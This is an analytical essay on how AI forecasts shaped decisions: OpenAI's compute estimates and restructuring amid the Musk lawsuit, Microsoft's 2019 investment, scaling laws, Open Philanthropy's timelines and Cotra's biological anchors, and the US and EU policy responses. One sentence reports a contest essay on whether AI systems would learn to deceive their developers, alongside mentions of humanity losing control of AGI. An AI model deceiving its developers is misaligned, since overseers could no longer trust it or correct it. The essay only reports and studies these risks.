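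In private notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million in 2018 and added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The founders were redesigning the organisation for expenses that were still years away. Still, $150 million was more than the roughly $135 million that the non-profit ever raised, by OpenAI's 2024 count, so it would soon have run short of money even under a much more modest forecast. The $10 billion figure made it pointless to look for a few more donors, and the notes record Musk's warning that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw it.

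The forecast of computing needs is a recorded reason for OpenAI's reorganisation, and the best-documented one of its period, but there were others. Musk had suggested an ordinary corporation with a parallel non-profit in November 2015, before anyone had estimated the compute. Pay was another problem, because OpenAI, as a non-profit, had no shares of its own to offer and its rivals did. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a February 2016 message in which Brockman put one candidate's pay at Facebook at $800,000 a year. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay. Musk also forwarded an article about China's plans for AI in July 2017 and called them "another reason to change course".

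In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. This makes it less likely that the compute estimate was their only motive, although they were explaining why they had not resisted Musk's demand for control, not saying that they wanted a company in order to get rich. The admission is unlikely to have been selectively edited, since OpenAI published it and it also appears among the court filings in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

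Musk says that during these years OpenAI took charitable donations and turned them into a business. His lawyer told the jury that Musk's $38 million in donations created a charitable trust and that the for-profit company breached it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Musk testified that he had expected his proposed majority stake to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

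Both sides quoted selectively. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting any new body to remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI published fuller notes of the call, in which Musk asked how to get from a non-profit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". The lawyers also quoted Brockman's note that it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert the non-profit without Musk. OpenAI replied that Brockman was explaining why he and Sutskever would not accept Musk's terms and then break them. That reading is possible, but Brockman also wrote in the same notes that "the true answer is that we want him out".

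Musk and OpenAI dispute what the forecast entitled anyone to do, but they hardly disagree about the forecast itself. Musk accepts in his own filing that the founders became concerned in 2017 that AGI would need more money than charitable donations could supply. He had little to gain by conceding this, so his concession is better evidence than OpenAI's repeated assertions of the same thing.

In May 2026 a jury found after two hours that Musk had sued too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge dismissed the case and Musk promised to appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The litigation of 2024 to 2026 did add documents and sworn testimony, including Brockman's notes.

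Sutskever's $10 billion estimate was far too low as a budget. Brockman testified that OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). The Standard's *OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* also reports a target of about $600 billion through 2030. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Sutskever was estimating the hardware needed to build AGI, and much of the $50 billion goes on serving customers.

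The hardware forecast is one likely source of the error. Tenfold gains each year for four years would have made chips 10,000 times faster by 2021. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2022 was only about eight times as fast at the relevant arithmetic as its 2017 chip, so OpenAI had to buy much of the speed that Sutskever had expected engineers to provide. He also predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years and that AI would consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by the summer of 2020.

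None of this would have changed the choice of structure, because a laboratory living on donations could afford neither $10 billion nor $50 billion. Musk's competing forecast was more pessimistic. In December 2018 he wrote that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI had a 0% chance of mattering beside Google and its London laboratory, DeepMind, and that it needed "billions per year immediately". OpenAI received $1 billion from Microsoft seven months later.

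### Microsoft's first billion

Microsoft had already turned down an OpenAI request that came with bigger promises. In 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers for the Dota project, and Altman told Nadella the project would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". A Microsoft cloud executive replied that the cost made it "a non-starter", according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI took the project to Google. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" on a visit to OpenAI.

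Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had been sceptical too. On 12 June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates to explain why he had changed his mind and become "very, very worried". In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, Scott (2019) says he was wrong to dismiss the game-playing contests between laboratories, because the same infrastructure had gone on to produce language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights, even with the design available. Google had already had the model for at least six months before that. BERT-like models had just raised Google Search by 10 percentage points on one of the question-answering measures that Microsoft tracked.

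Nadella replied the same day, copying in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, and called it a "very good email that explains, why I want us to do this". GeekWire says he forwarded the email to Hood, but the exhibit shows a reply to Scott with the note "Amy - fyi". As the present tense of "want" indicates, Nadella already wanted the deal, so the email probably did more to persuade Hood than to persuade him. The document has an advantage over most of the evidence about OpenAI because neither side in Musk's lawsuit chose to make it public. It came out through the US government's antitrust case against Google, as Confino (2024) explains in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*. Much of it remains redacted.

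Almost everything legible in the email is about the past or the present. The statement that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of machine learning is an assessment that anyone could have checked in June 2019 by counting machines and months. To decide to invest $1 billion, Microsoft also needed some beliefs about the future, for instance that large models would keep getting more useful.

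Some of those beliefs appear in other documents. That month Scott and Hood asked the board to approve the investment. GeekWire quotes Scott's vague, conditional forecast in the memo that without OpenAI, gaps in experience and talent would make Microsoft's own programme "time-consuming and risky". Another argument in the memo was that Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, needed a customer demanding enough to show what infrastructure Microsoft should build. Hood expected the main financial return to come from Azure's revenue if OpenAI succeeded. None of these arguments depends on AGI arriving by a particular date.

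Nadella has since given a reason that looks further ahead. He testified that he and Scott had judged OpenAI's work on large language models more promising than other approaches. In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), he recalled that Altman brought him the scaling laws paper in 2019 as evidence that such models would work at scale. But the paper appeared in January 2020, six months after the deal. Altman may have shown him early results, or Nadella may have merged two memories. Without a document from 2019, only Nadella's later account supports the forecast as a reason for the deal, whereas the fear of being behind is documented.

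Microsoft also had a contrary forecast. Gates wanted the company to build its own AI, and Nadella remembers him predicting that "you're going to burn this billion dollars", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*. The board still approved the investment in OpenAI, which the companies announced in July 2019. Within six months they had built a supercomputer, which OpenAI used to train its language model GPT-3. Gates's prediction proved wrong, as Microsoft later came to own about 27% of OpenAI.

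### Scaling laws as a planning tool

The paper Nadella remembered is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. It let laboratories estimate what they would get from more compute before they paid for it.

A language model is trained to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Its error, called the *loss*, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero. Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss *L* fell smoothly as the compute *C* grew, along a power law:

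*L* = (310,000,000 / *C*)^0.05

Here *C* is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The formula assumes that the laboratory divides its compute well between model size and training, and that it has enough text to train on.

Because this is a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.89. The loss therefore falls reliably but slowly, and halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute.

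Suppose a laboratory has trained a model with 1 petaflop/s-day of compute, got the loss that the formula gives, 2.66, and is considering using 3,640 petaflop/s-days, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. The formula predicts that the larger model's loss will be 2.66 × 3,640^−0.05, or about 1.76. A loss of 2.66 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among about 14 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 1.76 to a choice among about 6. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that the trend had continued over a further hundredfold increase in compute with only small deviations.

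Small errors in the slope lead to large errors in the compute estimate over such distances. If the true exponent were 0.045 instead of 0.05, reaching 1.76 would take about 9,000 petaflop/s-days, two and a half times the budget.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper on GPT-3, cites the scaling analysis as the reason for training much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that with ten times the compute, a laboratory should make its model about 5.5 times larger and its training text only 1.8 times longer. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that this advice was wrong and that model and text should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the 280-billion-weight Gopher on the same compute because it had trained on more than four times as much text. The forecast's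 main prediction was correct, but its advice on model size had led OpenAI to make GPT-3 too large for its computing budget.

In a 2021 paper, Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft and Mark Sellke of Harvard argued that models need many more weights than researchers had thought. According to GeekWire's *AI Dreams*, the paper also helped convince Nadella and other Microsoft leaders to spend billions more on infrastructure. It gave a mathematical reason to expect model size to matter, but did not forecast what a given sum would buy.

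OpenAI used small models to predict the final loss of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Its researchers trained the small models in the same way as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant to their losses. The constant represents the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because no model can predict text perfectly. Their prediction of GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI code kept out of the training data was very accurate.

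Altman has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. At the same price for compute, a run a ten-thousandth of the size would cost about $10,000, so a whole series of trial runs is a cheap way to guard against design mistakes. The predicted curve also gives engineers an early warning that something is broken if a large run starts to drift above it. But according to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, the researchers made the published prediction shortly after the run had started. That prediction came too late to have caused the decision to begin, so it fails the hoop test. Scaling laws very probably did influence the decision, but through earlier curves that OpenAI has not shown.

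A predicted loss can justify a training run only to someone who already believes that a lower loss will be worth the money. It doesn't show what the model will be able to do, because the loss is an average over every kind of token, and getting better at arithmetic or coding changes that average very little. OpenAI's researchers tried to forecast one ability directly. They used runs with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often it would solve a set of short programming problems. Their predictions were good for most of the problems, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest.

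Results on another test reversed direction. In this test, a model is told how a bet turned out and must decide whether taking it was right, given the odds at the time. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger, increasingly basing their answers on the bet's result. Extending that trend would have led to a prediction that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it got nearly every question right.

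## Open Philanthropy's timeline estimates and its grants, 2015–2023

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, used AI forecasts to decide how much attention AI deserved compared with malaria, farm animal welfare and pandemics. It grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Unusually for a funder, it published its AI forecasts along with its priorities, so outsiders can compare the two.

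### A 10% chance by 2036

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, announced plans to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for that year. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also find a chance of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would find at least 1%.

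A colleague, Muehlhauser (2015), had already reviewed the evidence in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* and concluded that we know "very little". The survey he thought most useful had asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median dates were 2024 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance, and the mean dates were 2034 and 2072. Other forecasters had extrapolated computing prices to estimate when a machine would match the human brain, but their estimates of the brain's computing power differed by many orders of magnitude. Muehlhauser's own 70% range was 10 to 120 years, though he said he might have given 15 to 90 on another day.

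Karnofsky gave all this little weight, mainly because he thought the scientists had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers who were also his friends, Jacob Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Amodei and Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Together with three others, the researchers listed the kinds of reasoning that AI still lacked and considered how hard each would be to develop. It was not clear that the list was long, or that anything on it would require decades of trial and error. Taken together, the group's opinions pointed to a probability of 10% or more.

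That was enough because Open Philanthropy compared causes by expected value. Suppose a year of a senior employee's time would do 20 times as much good on AI as on the next-best cause if transformative AI came by 2036, and no good otherwise. AI would then be the better choice at any probability above 5%, so raising the estimate from 10% to 40% wouldn't change the choice. Karnofsky never published such a multiple, but in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he judged the stakes high enough to "more than" compensate for a discount of that size.

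The forecast also weakened an objection he had taken seriously. If transformative AI were many decades away, researchers would probably build it with methods so different from those of 2016 that early safety work would be useless. This objection mattered less if there was a real chance that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years.

Karnofsky wrote that without this view AI would probably still have been one of the funder's focus areas, but that the view was important to ranking it so highly. Decision-makers seldom describe such counterfactuals. The forecast therefore seems to have affected how much effort the cause received more than whether it received any. That effort was mainly time. In the companion post, the funder promised AI a larger share of senior staff time than any other focus area and said that this time was scarcer than money.

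This stated reason is a strong one because Karnofsky gave it at the time and claimed only a limited effect for it. The best rival explanation is that he already wanted to work on AI. Open Philanthropy's earlier brief investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had called it plausible that machines would perform most human cognitive tasks this century, and the funder had co-financed a round of AI safety grants in 2015. Karnofsky had long considered the cause important and neglected. He was also both the forecaster and the decision-maker, and *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) explains that the organisation deliberately put major weight on the views of individual leaders. One point against the rival explanation is that he named findings that would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied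 list of unsolved problems.

Nobody can score the estimate until 2036, and even then "at least 10%" will be compatible with either outcome. Alexander Berger, by then the funder's chief executive, called it "very prescient" in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025), but he was assessing his own organization's record.

### Cotra's biological anchors

After basing its 2016 figure on conversations that outsiders could not examine, Open Philanthropy had Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher on its staff, build a model open to outside scrutiny. She posted it in September 2020 and asked readers not to share it widely because its conclusions did not yet reflect the funder's "institutional view" (Cotra, 2020, *Draft report on AI timelines*).

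The model first estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, the "anchors". Three of them assume a neural network that does about as much computing per second as the human brain. These three differ in the *horizon*, which is how long the network must work on a task before it gets useful feedback. With a longer horizon, the network needs more compute to get each piece of feedback.

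| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Median FLOP by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computing from birth to adulthood, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | Network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ |
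| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within weeks to years | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ |
| Evolution | All the computing in animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ |

Training GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, had taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cotra put a wide probability distribution around each median. According to Epoch AI's guide to the model, she divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

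The last column reflects Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until researchers ran out of improvements. She then estimated how much compute a laboratory could afford. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and she expected that to double every two and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion by 2025 and to keep growing. Multiplying spending by FLOP per dollar gives the compute available in any year. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the share of her overall distribution of compute requirements that falls below that amount.

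By 2040, for example, prices would have halved eight times and a dollar would buy about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the largest run then cost $100 billion, it would use 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than the median requirement for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors but less than for the other four. Cotra added up the probabilities year by year and estimated about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050.

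Two years later she moved her median to about 2040 and her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to about 35%. The main reason was that she now counted a system able to automate most AI research as transformative, because it could soon produce one that automated the rest of science. She had also found that her starting price for compute was nearly ten times too high.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, finds that Cotra did well on the parts of her forecast that looked strangest. Spending and hardware prices moved roughly as she expected, and more compute kept producing better AI. Her large error was to assume, based mostly on one study of image recognition, that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year. The actual figure for leading models was about 3. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold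 a year instead of 3.6-fold, which over five years comes to about 140,000-fold instead of 600-fold. With the measured rates, a later version of the model gives a forecast of 2030.

Cotra had said in the report that algorithms were the part she had researched least. Her median may also be less wrong than it looks, because she defined transformative AI as software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Matthew Barnett, who replied to the 2025 criticism of Open Philanthropy discussed below, still thought 2050 was a reasonable median for AI that met this definition, though his own was about 2045.

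### What the model changed

Karnofsky's decision had depended on the chance of transformative AI by 2036, although Cotra's median attracted most of the attention. Her model put that chance at 15%, which supported his "at least 10%" and gave no reason to change the priority. Cotra wrote in 2022 that the later rise to 35% should in theory shift money towards AI from causes such as biosecurity, but that in practice it would not, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than it could find and assess good grants for. The biggest change she expected in her own behaviour was being less sheepish about urgency when recruiting people.

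Yearly grant totals can't show whether Cotra's timeline estimates affected Open Philanthropy's spending on AI, because a few large grants dominate them. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to start a centre on security and emerging technology. Grants this large make the total rise sharply one year and fall the next, regardless of what anyone thought about timelines. The only evidence connecting Cotra's estimates to the amount spent on AI in a given year is timing.

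The timing of the grants also fits badly with the change in Cotra's forecast. A few months after she brought her median forward by ten years, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on global catastrophic risks, the part of its work that includes AI. It did so because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been financing many of the same organisations. The pause ended early in 2023, but Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reports that the expansion that year was "more about staffing than funding" and that grants in this area had not yet increased much.

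Berger also describes an internal review, begun at the end of 2022, of how to divide money between catastrophic risks and global health. The review favoured catastrophic risks for three main reasons, two of them unrelated to AI timelines. One was that the funder's assets had fallen by about half during 2022, which weakened the case for global health more because many grants there were only just good enough to make. The other was that, without FTX's money, Berger's team expected less than half as much future funding for catastrophic risks. By the team's rule of thumb, that more than doubled the value of each extra dollar spent on them.

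The third reason, the sudden prominence of AI, did involve a change of expectations. Berger wrote that some colleagues had already assumed a high probability of such breakthroughs, but that the rapid advances had led him personally to expect "more transformative outcomes". This is a stated reason from the person in charge, but it concerns how much AI would matter, and he credited the change to watching AI improve, not to anyone's model. Shorter timelines became an explicit argument for the pace of giving only with the spending increases of 2025 and 2026.

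### Paying for a change of mind

Two funders offered money to anyone who could show that their forecasts were wrong. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, announced prizes of up to $1.5 million. It published a 20% estimate of the probability of AGI by 2043 and offered $500,000 for an argument that moved that estimate below 10% or above 45%. It chose those levels because it expected changes of that size to alter its spending substantially.

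Few funders have come this close to publishing a threshold for changing their plans. Readers could tell that even an excellent argument for 30% would have changed the fund's plans little. The fund collapsed with FTX before the contest closed, so nobody learned whether it would have done what it said.

Open Philanthropy ran a successor essay contest in 2023 on the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance that humanity would lose control of AGI with catastrophic results. It paid $225,000 to six winners. The contest set no thresholds, and the judges said they did not endorse everything in the winning essays. One winner argued from interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Another estimated a less than 1% chance that AI systems would by default learn to deceive their developers.

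Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and among the first to warn that AI could destroy humanity, later complained that all the money had gone to arguments for longer timelines and lower risk, while events pointed to shorter timelines and higher risk. A commenter who disagreed with him about much else had the impression that Open Philanthropy would not have held the contest if FTX had not started one, and that it was not excited by the entries. No grant is known to have changed because of the entries.

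### Did long timelines hold back the money?

Yudkowsky's complaint about the contest was part of a broader criticism of Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, dated 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that the funder and its allies at Oxford had held two bad beliefs: that the median estimate for AGI was at least 30 years away, and that the chance of ruin was 10% or less. He wrote that these beliefs had been "in control of funding" and that the funder had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the view that would decide whether MIRI got money. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines had influenced substantial funding before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

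He got a good deal of it, though mostly from people with ties to the funder. One researcher, who had worked at a centre the funder supported, agreed that in 2020 the funder's view was roughly a 30-year median and a 10% chance of ruin. But he thought this had made little difference to its technical grants, since nearly everyone prefers to prepare for the cases where AI comes early, which are easier to influence. Another commenter cited the 2016 post and argued that if staff had simply assumed AI was over 30 years off, their grants would have been very different.

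In a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the person who oversaw the funder's AI work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky, wrote that as of 2021 he had put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2060. He conceded that this might count as a bad forecast, since he now thought transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031. But he had spent significant time asking what the funder should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and he had considered a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 "plenty to motivate urgent action". He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have made things worse, because many of them wanted more money for technical research and less for policy.

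These recollections come from interested parties, and so does Yudkowsky's, since MIRI had sought the funder's money. The 2016 post supports Karnofsky's side and was published before any of them had a reputation to defend in this argument. Yudkowsky had rejected this kind of evidence in advance. He compared a public concession of a 10% chance to an expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within the week. The comparison fits the funder's public statements better than its grants, because the funder was also paying for work to reduce the risk.

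This counts as a missed decision only if someone had a better forecast that the funder could have known about, and people at Oxford did. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, replied to Yudkowsky with the results of a 2017 exercise in which eight people at the university's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probabilities for AGI year by year. Their median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy also had timelines of 10 to 20 years then. This evidence weakens Yudkowsky's claim about Oxford but supports his case against the funder, which could easily have learned of the shorter estimates.

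Choosing among them at the time was harder. MacAskill also recalled two leading safety researchers arguing for five-year timelines in 2017. They were right about the importance of scale, but their date was much too early. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, erred far more in the other direction. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, although Cotra had already published a forecast of $1 billion for 2025. Her model implied faster progress than most of what an outsider could have consulted in 2020.

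The evidence is mixed on the charge that Open Philanthropy crowded out better views. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, said that he had put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030, and that playing with the model had changed his mind. This counts against the charge, because the report gave critics a way to reach a different answer. Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson published a follow-up that implied shorter timelines two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who had worked on it said that the basic model existed by December 2021.

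One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared drawing others into building AI. Another said that Open Philanthropy's own account of a grant to MIRI gave a possible range of $500,000 to $1.5 million, and that it chose the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. If so, MIRI received less money because of its reputation, and it is not clear that a shorter timeline would have increased the grant.

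A better forecast would not have changed Open Philanthropy's decision to make AI a priority, since a 10% chance was already enough, but it might have changed how much the funder spent. Berger's rule of thumb implies that the ratio of a cause's spending to all other spending should rise in proportion to the cause's value. If AI grants have value only if transformative AI arrives by 2036, then moving from Cotra's 15% to the roughly 50% implied by the Oxford group's median should have more than tripled that ratio for AI.

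Open Philanthropy had enough money but not enough staff. Karnofsky said in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money, and Cotra said in 2022 that the shortage was in finding and assessing grants. Open Philanthropy did not launch a big hiring round for its catastrophic-risk teams until 2023. Training someone to judge grants takes years, so a funder that expected AGI in the early 2030s had good reason to start hiring in 2017 or 2018. If long timelines hurt Open Philanthropy's work, the most likely way is by delaying this hiring for several years.

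## Governments from "decades away" to safety institutes and compute thresholds, 2016–2024

### The White House report of 2016

In May 2016 Karnofsky treated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 as enough to make AI a priority. Five months later the Obama administration published its main statement on AI policy, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). By contrast, the president's science adviser and the chief technology officer wrote in its cover letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

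The council's technology committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades". It defined general AI as a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The committee concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy".

The committee could draw on five public workshops and 161 written responses. Professional bodies mostly supported its view. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) excerpts submissions in which the main American AI association wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, and a group within the Association for Computing Machinery called it decades away and perhaps impossible. The committee also pointed to past over-optimism. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted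 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

Some of the committee's other evidence supported an earlier date, or no date in particular. It cited a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin-flip, but that is as much a reason to doubt "at least decades" as to doubt an early date. It also cited the survey of AI researchers that Muehlhauser had found most useful, in which half the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. A straight line between the most-cited scientists' median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance, 2024 and 2050, passes through 28% in 2036, which is hard to describe as very unlikely. The survey used a slightly easier definition, covering most human jobs rather than every cognitive task, but the committee didn't mention the earlier date.

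The committee gave the forecast as one reason for the policy. It also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears about superintelligence were justified. That would make the forecast irrelevant, but the argument was plausible only if general AI was far away. A government that expected general AI within ten years might have wanted to know who was training the largest models, and the committee did not propose requiring companies to report this.

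A forecast that allowed for general AI arriving sooner would probably not have changed much in 2016. President Obama told *Wired* that he had directed his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, and that if general AI appeared on the horizon in three or five decades, later generations would see it coming. The most likely change would have been more money for safety research, which the committee already supported in general terms.

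In case its forecast was wrong, the committee recommended that officials watch for milestones and report them to senior leaders. It listed three kinds that researchers had suggested: success at broader and less structured tasks, a single method replacing several separate ones, and *transfer learning*, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to new ones. Its example of transfer was a hypothetical model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. The administration that asked for the reports left office three months later. By 2020, GPT-3 was good evidence of progress on the second and third kinds of milestone.

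As with Karnofsky's estimate, nobody can score the 20-year forecast until 2036, but it looks much less safe than it did.

### The gap in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, so a program that screened job applicants would face strict duties that a spam filter would not. GPT-3, released in 2020, did not fit this scheme because it had no particular use and could be the basis for hundreds of products. The proposal contained no rules for its developer.

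*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) traces the first warnings to the public consultation of August 2021, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on AI risks, and others raised the problem. Uuk runs FLI's European policy work and so has an interest in this account. But Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also told AFP that his organisation had recommended covering systems with a range of uses when work on the Act began (Firstpost, *ChatGPT shakes up European Union's plans to regulate artificial intelligence*, 2023). Also in August 2021, more than 100 academics at Stanford warned that nobody understood what such models could do or when they would fail.

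The forecast in these warnings was that a few large models would become the infrastructure for much of the AI that people used. In a Science|Business article, FLI's Mark Brakel predicted that AI would turn up in sectors nobody had considered, so lawmakers would have to keep amending the law. A Commission spokesman replied that the Act was meant to scrutinise the intended use, not "the technology as such", and that the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list. Percy Liang, one of the Stanford academics, partly agreed with the Commission. He thought it made sense to start with applications because nobody yet knew how to evaluate the underlying models.

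The Council, where member governments negotiate, and the European Parliament then changed the proposal several times:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft in the Council | Outside the Act unless used for a purpose it covers |
| May 2022 | French draft in the Council | Inside the Act if it might be used in high-risk systems |
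| December 2022 | Council position | Some duties for developers, with the details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | A separate set of duties for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all, stricter ones for models posing "systemic risk" |

The Slovenian draft explicitly excluded general-purpose systems because, according to Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), they had no "intended purpose" in the Act's sense. France reversed this six months before ChatGPT came out, as Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) records. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed that developers assess foreseeable misuse and submit to an independent assessment before release. As evidence, it included a graph of the growing computation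 behind models such as GPT-3 and noted that GPT-3 had unexpectedly learned to write simple programs.

ChatGPT changed how governments responded to a problem they already knew about. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the Parliament's work on the Act, said in Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) that in the autumn of 2022 the Council still thought it was too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. This fits the December position, which accepted duties in principle but postponed deciding how they would work. Tudorache and a colleague presented a plan for stricter duties in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release.

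Negotiators wrote the final rules in a hurry. Before the fourth round of talks between the institutions, in October 2023, a note by the Council of the European Union described possible compromises on foundation models "without concrete drafting proposals". In November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, Germany, France and Italy tried to exempt the models, presumably to protect European developers such as Mistral. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), in a file dated 6 December, still had new changes marked in bold two days before negotiators reached a deal.

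Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who was the Act's main drafter, thinks this haste damaged the law. In an interview quoted in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he recalled that ChatGPT appeared a week before the Council was due to finish its draft, creating "enormous time pressure". Lawmakers added a section on models to an almost finished text without adapting the rest. The article criticizes the whole Act, but acknowledges that many of the provisions it objects to predate ChatGPT.

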